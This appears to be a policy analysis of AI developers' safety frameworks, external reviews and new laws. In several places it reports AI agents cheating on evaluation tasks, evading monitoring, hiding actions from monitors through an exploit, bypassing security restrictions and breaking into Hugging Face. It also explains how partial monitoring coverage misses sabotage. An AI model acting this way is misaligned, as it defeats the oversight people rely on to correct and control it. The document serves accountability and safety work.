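OpenAI's reviews could improve its decisions even if nobody outside the company sees the reviews, but outsiders can judge the arguments only if OpenAI publishes enough of them.

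### Common failures

#### Labels without a scale

Anthropic's summary tables use words such as "low" and "very low" without giving the probabilities they stand for. Two readers could both accept a rating of "very low" while one takes it to mean one chance in 10,000 and the other takes it to mean one in 100. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, the first probability implies 1,000 expected deaths and the second implies 100,000.

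Anthropic may not be able to estimate these probabilities precisely, but it could give a broad range and say what evidence would move a threat into the next category. In April, it said the risk of misalignment was higher than before but kept the rating at "very low". A range could have shown readers how much the risk had risen.

#### Tests that no longer discriminate

A test is saturated, and no longer useful for ruling out a danger, once models with very different abilities all get nearly full marks. In February, Anthropic hoped to develop new ways to assess automated research because its current methods were becoming saturated. By August, its task-based tests had begun to "saturate", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), and the company was less confident in its rating.

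It was right to say so, but a long table of near-perfect scores can still make an assessment look better supported than it is. A clearer report would separate results that still affect the rating from those that only show how quickly the tests became too easy. If the rating now depends mainly on staff judgement, readers should be able to see which staff made it and how much they disagreed.

#### Changes readers don't see

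After Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep its practice in line with that description or report noteworthy changes. Under its policy, it will generally report them in the next edition, so readers may wait up to six months to learn of a change. That is a long time if the change affects a main safeguard. A dated list of changes on the company's website would be easy to keep and would let outsiders see whether a rating is still based on current facts.

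Anthropic didn't know the classifiers were missing, so a list would not have revealed the problem any earlier. To catch unintended changes, the company would have to test regularly whether each safeguard is working for every group of users.

#### Marginal risk that hides absolute risk

In its February report, Anthropic defined absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. This definition helps assess whether everyone could safely behave as Anthropic does, but it doesn't measure the risk the industry actually poses. Version 3.4 of the policy also calls for an analysis of the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards.

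The earlier worked example shows how much these figures can differ. In it, five developers sell equally capable models. One has safeguards that would hold the yearly chance of a successful attack to 3.8% if every developer used them, but the other four have none. Under the February definition, the first developer's absolute risk is 3.8%, because the definition assumes that everyone else does the same. Its marginal risk is close to zero because attackers can use another model. The actual chance of a successful attack is still 33%.

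If the careful company then removes its safeguards, its marginal risk remains close to zero. Each of the five companies could truthfully report that its model adds almost no risk, even though together they have made a catastrophe far more likely.

Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal contribution is small. It must also disclose more if it finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal argument. But Anthropic itself decides whether the absolute risk is high and how much the marginal argument matters. No rating in either edition seems to be above "low", so these extra duties have probably not applied yet.

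A company can make this kind of argument more honest by giving its estimate of the total danger before mentioning any rival. In the example, readers would see the 33% first, along with the company's reasons for releasing its model anyway.

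## Arranging external review

Readers of the public version of a Risk Report have to trust Anthropic about the parts it removed. External reviewers can see some of that material and tell readers whether it matters. But companies use the term "external review" for four different jobs, which require different kinds of access.

| Job | Access the reviewer needs | What the reviewer can usually publish | Can the reviewer delay anything? |
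|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, ideally without safeguards and with its full written reasoning | Results, minus details that would help attackers | Only if the developer has agreed to wait |
| Criticising a risk report | The full text, the evidence behind it and staff who can answer questions | Disagreements, and an opinion on the redactions | Not under Anthropic's policy |
| Checking procedures | Dated records of tests, approvals and staff complaints | Whether the company followed its own rules | No, because the check looks back at past decisions |
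| Investigating an incident | Logs, transcripts and the affected systems, before anyone changes them | Causes and failures, often after the company has fixed the security holes | No formal power, though a company may hold work back until it has the findings |

Anthropic failed to run its biological weapons classifiers for its contractors, a problem that several kinds of review could have missed. Someone testing the public version of Claude would have found the classifiers working. A critic of the February report would have read that they were among Anthropic's main protections, and a procedural reviewer could have confirmed that the report had the right approvals. Finding the gap required checking which traffic the classifiers were screening.

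### When Anthropic must arrange a review

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must complete a full external review if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company has concluded crosses its automated research threshold.

| | Not significantly redacted | Significantly redacted |
|---|---|---|
| **No highly capable model** | Optional | Optional |
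| **At least one highly capable model** | Optional | Mandatory |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require a review in any of the three optional cases, and Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly. A review the Trust requests can cover the whole report or only some sections. It can also be private, so the public might never learn what the reviewers thought.

The rule makes some sense because outsiders can criticise an unredacted report themselves. But a report can have few redactions and still leave out most of the evidence. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it found no redactions to comment on, yet the section relied substantially on unpublished tests, monitoring and a staff survey. Leaving evidence out of a report doesn't count as redacting it, so it can't trigger a review.

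The rule also covers only the danger from automated research. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and Anthropic redacted most of its argument that the safeguards were adequate, the company would not have to arrange a review unless the Trust asked for one.

The Trust can declare a report significantly redacted even if Anthropic's executives disagree, but it cannot declare a model highly capable. Its right to request a review is therefore more useful than its power to declare a report redacted. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested a review for the August report.

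Neither of the 2026 reports met both conditions, because Anthropic had not concluded that any model crossed the research threshold. METR reviewed the research section of both reports anyway. It is still unclear whether Anthropic's November declaration will make a review of the next report mandatory.

### What a full review involves

Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewers and needs the Trust's approval. Reviewers must have experience in testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and must understand how such tests can mislead. Their organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their managers can't have one either, and they can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic.

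The rule on income is looser. Anthropic's example of reviewers to avoid is teams that rely "entirely" on it and its peers for their income, standing and future. An organisation that earned 90% of its income from AI developers could arguably still qualify as a reviewer, although it would have a reason not to upset them.

Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust. Every section has to go to at least one reviewer, but Anthropic can divide the sections among specialists. It can withhold material from reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not simply because the material is sensitive.

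It then asks for public comments within 30 days. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for those comments before it publishes the report or releases a model. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may require this later. That would be a significant improvement, because the trustees could read the criticism before making a decision.

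Reviewers have to answer four questions about the report:

- Does it contain enough information to assess the risks?
- How strong are its reasoning and analysis?
- Which of its key claims do the reviewers dispute, and why?
- What else could Anthropic do to reduce the risks?

Reviewers also assess how much Anthropic redacted, whether its reasons are acceptable, and whether it fairly balanced its own interests against the public's. They say whether any redacted passage bears on their disagreements with the report. This is especially useful to outsiders, who otherwise can't tell whether a dispute depends on evidence they haven't seen.

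Reviewers must keep secrets such as a model's architecture, size and cost, but they can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

#### The annual check on procedure

About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer might, for instance, ask for proof that at least 200 employees received the full Risk Report, or that the board received quarterly updates on staff complaints about possible violations.

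The reviewer doesn't judge whether the results were safe, so Anthropic could pass by publishing a badly argued report on time and with the right signatures. The check is still worth having, because employees and trustees can't object to a report they never receive. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the findings. Anthropic has listed its own lapses before, so it could reasonably promise to publish these findings too.

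### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had completed three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments by May 2026.

| What METR reviewed | Access | Time from start to publication | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Full text, answers to a checklist, calls with staff | 69 days | The model might hide bad intentions without reasoning about them in writing |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Full text, answers to more than two dozen questions | 29 days | The alignment tests might miss problems if the model recognises a test |
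| Automated research section, February 2026 | Unpublished supporting document, answers to questions | 63 days | The evidence was too weak to support the rating |

METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. Only one of the three reviews would have met the current 30-day target, and none covered a whole Risk Report. METR did not examine the February sections on chemical and biological weapons.

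#### A correction in 2025

The pilot is the clearest example of a reviewer changing what a company knew. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). One was that training had not directly rewarded or penalised the model for its written reasoning. Doing so could teach the model to hide its intentions.

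Anthropic first answered that this pressure was negligible. When METR asked for more detail, the company investigated, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentations. It had managed only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because it doesn't depend on a single official account.

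#### Tests and monitoring in the Opus 4.6 review

Much of Anthropic's argument in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 depends on the assumption that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR, which reviewed the report, was unsure about this assumption. It had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring when their written reasoning was switched off. It had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks and Opus 4.5 in five, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

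METR recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code from 10% of use to nearly all of it. If a monitor checked a random 10% of sessions and caught all sabotage in them, a model that attempted sabotage in five sessions would still go undetected about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In this case, wider coverage would help much more than a better monitor.

METR thought all five of Anthropic's redactions were reasonable, although the company could have published some information from one of them with little downside. METR (2026) released its reviews of both the original report and a revised version, so readers can see which two significant objections and six minor ones METR dropped because of Anthropic's revisions.

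#### The survey of sixteen employees

METR was most critical of Anthropic's February section on automated research, which relied mainly on the staff survey about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR obtained the questions and found that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen employees had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have produced the same result.

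Five people had at first given a higher answer. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and counted everyone as answering no. METR pointed out in its original review that one of the five never directly answered the question.

METR had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on the respondents, and some of them may well have misread the question. But respondents who misread it in the other direction got no such message, and rechecking only the alarming answers can correct only mistakes that overstate the danger.

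METR recommended adding a survey answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, and asking more people more neutrally worded questions. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, since progress might also speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments while people still chose the research direction.

METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests showed limits to the model's abilities, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of research. That record of public use didn't exist before the model was released, so reviews after release can't replace good evidence beforehand.

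#### The right to veto a review

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's March and May reviews. It had agreed to let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if one never appeared. Anthropic made no changes to the May review, and METR reworded one minor point in the March one to reveal less about how the company trained its models.

METR described the veto as part of the pilot stage and wanted future restrictions limited to redactions. Even an unused veto can affect what a reviewer writes, because the reviewer knows that a harsher draft might never be published.

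### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

In August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published reports on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Separately, each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its system for monitoring agents.

The two researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

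The reviewers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the visit ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose anything it redacted.

Fixing security holes before describing them is reasonable, but the reviewers should have been free to disclose that redactions existed, as METR could at Anthropic. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the summary is short because the details are dangerous or because they are embarrassing. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future evaluations.

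### What came of the September promises

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees' access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR, an AI evaluator, employee-level access to its models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls this a pilot. OpenAI's best-documented agreement is with Apollo Research,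 which studies whether models scheme against their developers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, as Amodei promised | Four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control |
| Access | Similar to staff, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff |
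| Redactions | Only in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What the reviewer can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions |

Staff at Anthropic can share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it also lets the company keep a true and damaging remark out of the report if no document confirms it.

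Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the project. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether dangerous reasoning would be detectable.

METR will conduct two assessments at OpenAI, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training and publish its findings, though its "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

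Anthropic has therefore carried out the central part of its promise, while OpenAI has carried out a narrower version. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that access limited to chosen topics is not the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI linked the pilot to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. It may still widen access.

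Anthropic sorts its external evaluators into three tiers, and METR, the only one in the top tier, has the strongest terms. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need approval. Anthropic can therefore keep a biosecurity reviewer's findings private, which is a serious weakness because two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons.

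### Is six people enough?

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell responds that banks get whole teams of examiners whose methods draw on decades of experience. He says six people with access to everything an employee sees would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

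Suppose a company produces 1,000 documents relevant to safety in a few months, and its evaluators have time to study 60 of them, chosen at random. If 50 of the 1,000 reveal the same problem, the evaluators have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those 50. If only five reveal it, the chance falls to about 27%.

A small team can find common failures fairly reliably but will miss many rare ones. It can improve its chances by starting with the riskiest systems and listening to worried employees. METR and Redwood found serious flaws in three weeks with two people, probably because they focused on one monitoring system.

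SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is also too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from much of its work with Anthropic, because accountants generally have a conflict of interest if they have ever lived with or dated the people they audit. As written, Anthropic's rules for mandatory reviewers cover current relationships but not past ones, friendships or shared offices.

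METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. It called the company's February evidence inadequate and said the public version of the August report understated how fast research was accelerating. But METR could still share the company's assumptions without noticing, and reviewers from a different background would be more likely to question them.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Anthropic thinks it would be best in the long run for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that, until then, standards bodies and auditors could do something similar through voluntary schemes.

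Anthropic says it is not promising more external review now because "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice". Williams and Freund reply that even if this is true, Anthropic could help to create such organisations. A commitment to work with them would show demand for their services.

Anthropic has since made some progress on this. Besides METR and SecureBio, it works with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic's original point is still partly right, because a few new partnerships are not an established profession with shared standards. But it is now a weak reason for keeping the mandatory trigger so narrow, because METR has already reviewed two reports that didn't meet the trigger.

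#### Stating the level of assurance

Accountants distinguish between levels of assurance. In a limited review, they report only that they noticed nothing wrong. In a full audit, they gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion on the accounts. AI reviewers could use a similar scale, so that readers don't mistake a quick reading for a thorough investigation. A simple version might have four levels:

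| Level | What the reviewer does | What a reader can conclude from a good result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the report and evidence the company supplies | The argument holds if that evidence is accurate and complete |
| 2 | Also chooses what to request, interviews staff and tests models | The reviewer found no serious problem in the areas it examined |
| 3 | Also has continuing access and takes its own samples of logs and records | A widespread failure would probably have come to light |
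| 4 | Also checks that nobody could have hidden or altered the records | Even a dishonest company would find it hard to mislead the reviewer |

METR's review of the February research section fell between levels 1 and 2, because METR asked for more information but depended on what Anthropic sent. METR's embedded team could reach level 3 if it can take its own samples. Level 4 would be much harder, since reviewers would need a way to confirm that they had seen every relevant system, including those the company never mentioned. It would also be the most useful level for rivals or governments that want to check each other's promises.

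#### Paying for reviewers and finding them

A reviewer paid by the company it reviews may lose the work after a harsh report. Donations avoid that problem, but donors can withdraw or have ties to AI companies themselves. It would be better for all large developers to pay into a common fund and for a regulator or an independent board to choose the reviewers, though this would probably require a law.

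Few organisations have the necessary skills, which is why METR appears in almost every arrangement described here. It has reviewed Anthropic's reports, works inside the company, and is also assessing OpenAI. If METR tends to miss a type of problem, it could miss it at both companies. METR says it lacks the expertise to judge when automated research would become dangerous in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so a full review needs several organisations.

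Some of the most skilled reviewers have worked with the companies before. Apollo, for example, has worked with OpenAI to test the company's methods for preventing scheming. That experience should help Apollo ask better questions, but it may have to judge methods it helped to refine. Companies should at least disclose this kind of history alongside any financial ties.

#### Keeping secrets without emptying the report

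METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents could operate without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It offers one practical way to handle confidential evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

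Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to guess whether hidden evidence would change the result. The method works less well when the hidden evidence is important, as it was in METR's later study of the pace of research at Anthropic. Although METR could warn readers about the redactions, they still lacked the evidence they needed to check its conclusions.

#### Depending on the company's permission

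Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and regulators can order it to change how it operates. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, and it has no legal right to remain as a reviewer.

Voluntary agreements can reduce this dependence a little. A company could sign a two-year contract, promise six months' notice before ending it, and let the evaluators publish their account of why it ended. It could also agree not to release a model until the evaluators had finished a specified review, with a deadline so that they couldn't delay the release indefinitely.

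## Meeting the legal duties

The law now requires large AI developers to do some of what they used to do voluntarily. In California, they must publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise the risks of each new model on release, and report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has broader rules. But none of the three states requires a company to pause, set dated goals like those in Anthropic's Roadmap, or keep risk below a level the government chooses.

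### What the states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The most demanding duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about their models and report incidents, but only large developers can be fined under the law.

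A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company chooses its own thresholds. It must also describe its approach to using outside assessors, though the law doesn't specify how many to hire or what they should check. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

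When the company releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough, so this requirement mostly makes an existing practice mandatory. If the company redacts anything, it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

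Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the information these summaries call for. Unlike public Risk Reports, the summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

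SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous channel. These protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 almost word for word. The final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects and to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Pozza, Scott and White add in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. That power may matter more than the act's wording, because the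 office could eventually decide how much detail is enough.

SB 315, the Illinois law, was adopted in July 2026. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says this leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Law firms differ slightly on the timetable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework duty also starts in 2028, while the whistleblower rules and a disclosure filing take effect a year earlier.

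### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes, and the Act has no revenue test. Developers of these models must evaluate and secure them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

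Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by other means. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Signatories write their own risk tiers, but these must be measurable, describe capabilities and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

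Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California makes companies disclose to the public, while the EU makes them disclose to regulators. European officials may therefore see evidence that outside researchers never see.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main group covered | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Large frontier developers |
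| Published | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Framework; a report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus audit results |
| Sent to officials | Full framework and model reports | Summaries of internal-use risk | Same as California | Same as California |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
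| Can the company choose its thresholds? | Yes, within the Code's rules | Yes | Yes | Apparently yes |
| Outside review | Required, with exceptions | Not required | Not required | Annual audit |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

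### Enforcing a company's own policy

California's law requires a company to follow the safety framework it wrote, but doesn't set how safe the company has to be. Suppose Alder, one of the two hypothetical developers from earlier, promises not to release a model that passes more than three of ten tests of whether it can help with biological weapons. Birch sets its limit at eight. Each then releases a model that passes five. Alder has broken its framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Birch has complied with its framework, even though its model is just as dangerous.

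The law therefore gives companies a reason to make weaker or vaguer promises. Alder could also raise its limit to eight before the release. It would have to publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, but on a literal reading of the law it could release the model first. Alder would still have to summarise the test results in its transparency report on the day of release, so an attentive reader might notice that something had changed.

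Even so, this kind of enforcement is worth having. A company can no longer quietly ignore its published framework, and it can't make materially false statements about whether it is following it. But the fine is small. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would earn back a $1 million fine in about 26 minutes, while the EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

The EU also partly sets the standard itself. It names the risks, and the European Commission can find a company's risk management inadequate even if the company did everything it promised. But signatories still define their own risk tiers and initially decide how much risk is acceptable, so much depends on how willing officials are to disagree with them.

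### Why Anthropic and OpenAI keep two documents

Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Williams and Freund say its purpose is to meet the company's statutory obligations. The framework covers cyberattacks, which have no threshold in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and radiological and nuclear threats, which Anthropic dropped from that policy in 2026. The Responsible Scaling Policy, however, contains the more unusual promises, such as full Risk Reports and the conditional duty to delay.

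OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it wants to keep developing its own approach in the Preparedness Framework, including where that goes beyond the law, without making it depend on legal definitions or compute thresholds. This is sensible as far as it goes. Legal definitions change slowly and differ between jurisdictions, and a company shouldn't have to ignore a danger because no statute mentions it.

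The two companies also have a less flattering reason to keep the documents apart. California can fine a company for breaking its legal framework, so a cautious lawyer would want that document to contain only promises the company is sure it can keep. Neither company gives this as its motive, but the incentive exists either way, and it works against legislators who hoped to make the voluntary policies binding.

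### How OpenAI's two frameworks differ

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control, including self-improvement; harmful manipulation |
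| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, but none yet for manipulation |
| Models covered | No legal compute threshold | Models that meet the legal definitions |
| Main consequence | Safeguards at High; a halt in development at Critical until OpenAI specifies a standard | No release if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |
| Updating | OpenAI's choice | A yearly assessment, with material changes explained within 30 days |

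The lower figure for harm may change little in practice, even though an attack that killed 200 people would count under the new document and fall well below the old one's threshold. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, so a model moves up a level at about the same point in both documents. Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical in September, should therefore be in Tier 3 for cyber offence.

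OpenAI's figure also doesn't quite match California's, because it counts only deaths. SB 53 counts serious injuries as well, so an attack that killed ten people and badly injured 60 would qualify. The difference is probably loose drafting, since OpenAI's document elsewhere defines systemic risk to include everything California calls catastrophic.

A law can add a risk category without adding much protection, as happened with harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a category, and the EU Code brought back a similar one. But OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, has defined no tiers for it, and expects to deal with it mainly by monitoring models after release.

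The tiers for loss of control are new and more useful. A model reaches Tier 2 if it is both broadly equivalent to a human expert on long, complex tasks and able to reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A model that breaks out of a test but leaves a readable trail could therefore still be in Tier 1, which seems too low for a company whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

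Coverage of internal models is also limited. The document applies to models OpenAI has released, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model will get around oversight. SB 53 requires an account of catastrophic risk from internal use in general, and a model getting around oversight is only one example. The EU Code normally requires outside evaluators, but OpenAI writes that it "may" seek their input.

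### Which document binds

OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's SB 53, so breaking it can lead to a fine. Breaking OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not automatically violate the law.

The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI broke SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex would be much harder to prove today. The governance document, which came out after that dispute, has no specific rule that a model with High cyber ability needs misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use, so a critic would have to argue that OpenAI had accepted too much risk overall. It is unclear whether California's attorney general has acted on the complaint or on any other possible breach of SB 53.

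The law can still apply to the Preparedness Framework in two ways. The governance document refers to it for details of how OpenAI approves releases, so a court might treat those details as part of the framework the law requires. California law also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If OpenAI told the public it was following the Preparedness Framework and wasn't, the attorney general could enforce that ban against it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

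The voluntary policy can also be looser than the legal one. The Preparedness Framework has an exception for when a rival makes a risky release, but the governance document does not. OpenAI could therefore follow its voluntary policy and still break its legal one by releasing a model whose remaining risk it considered unacceptable. To comply with both, it would have to amend the legal document before the release or decide that the risk was acceptable.

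### Auditors and the federal proposals

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. The accord is not legally binding, so a company that dismissed an inconvenient auditor would risk bad publicity but not a fine.

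Two California bills addressed who such auditors might be. In its 2025 version, SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers who obtained a certificate would get some protection from lawsuits. That incentive makes it important that developers can't shop around for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency.

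The most ambitious federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated 22 July from Representative Jay Obernolte. It would require the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own framework. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework was adequate.

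That second check would close the gap between Alder and Birch, because a verifier could find Birch's limit too lax. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

The test they would apply is less reassuring, because the bill treats protection as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would save 100,000 lives through medical research but has a 1% chance of killing five million people. The expected deaths are 50,000, so the model passes if only lives are counted. Many people would refuse that gamble, and a developer that overestimated the medical benefits could justify a worse one.

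The bill would also fix a gap in incident reporting. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach to California. The federal bill drops the injury condition for both loss of control and stolen weights, so officials could learn of a failure before it hurt anyone.

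## Comparing the developers' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had a framework in force in December 2026. Four of the five had revised theirs that year, so older comparisons may be out of date. The table uses the latest version of each framework that appears to be public. For OpenAI, that is the Preparedness Framework, not the separate document it wrote for legal compliance.

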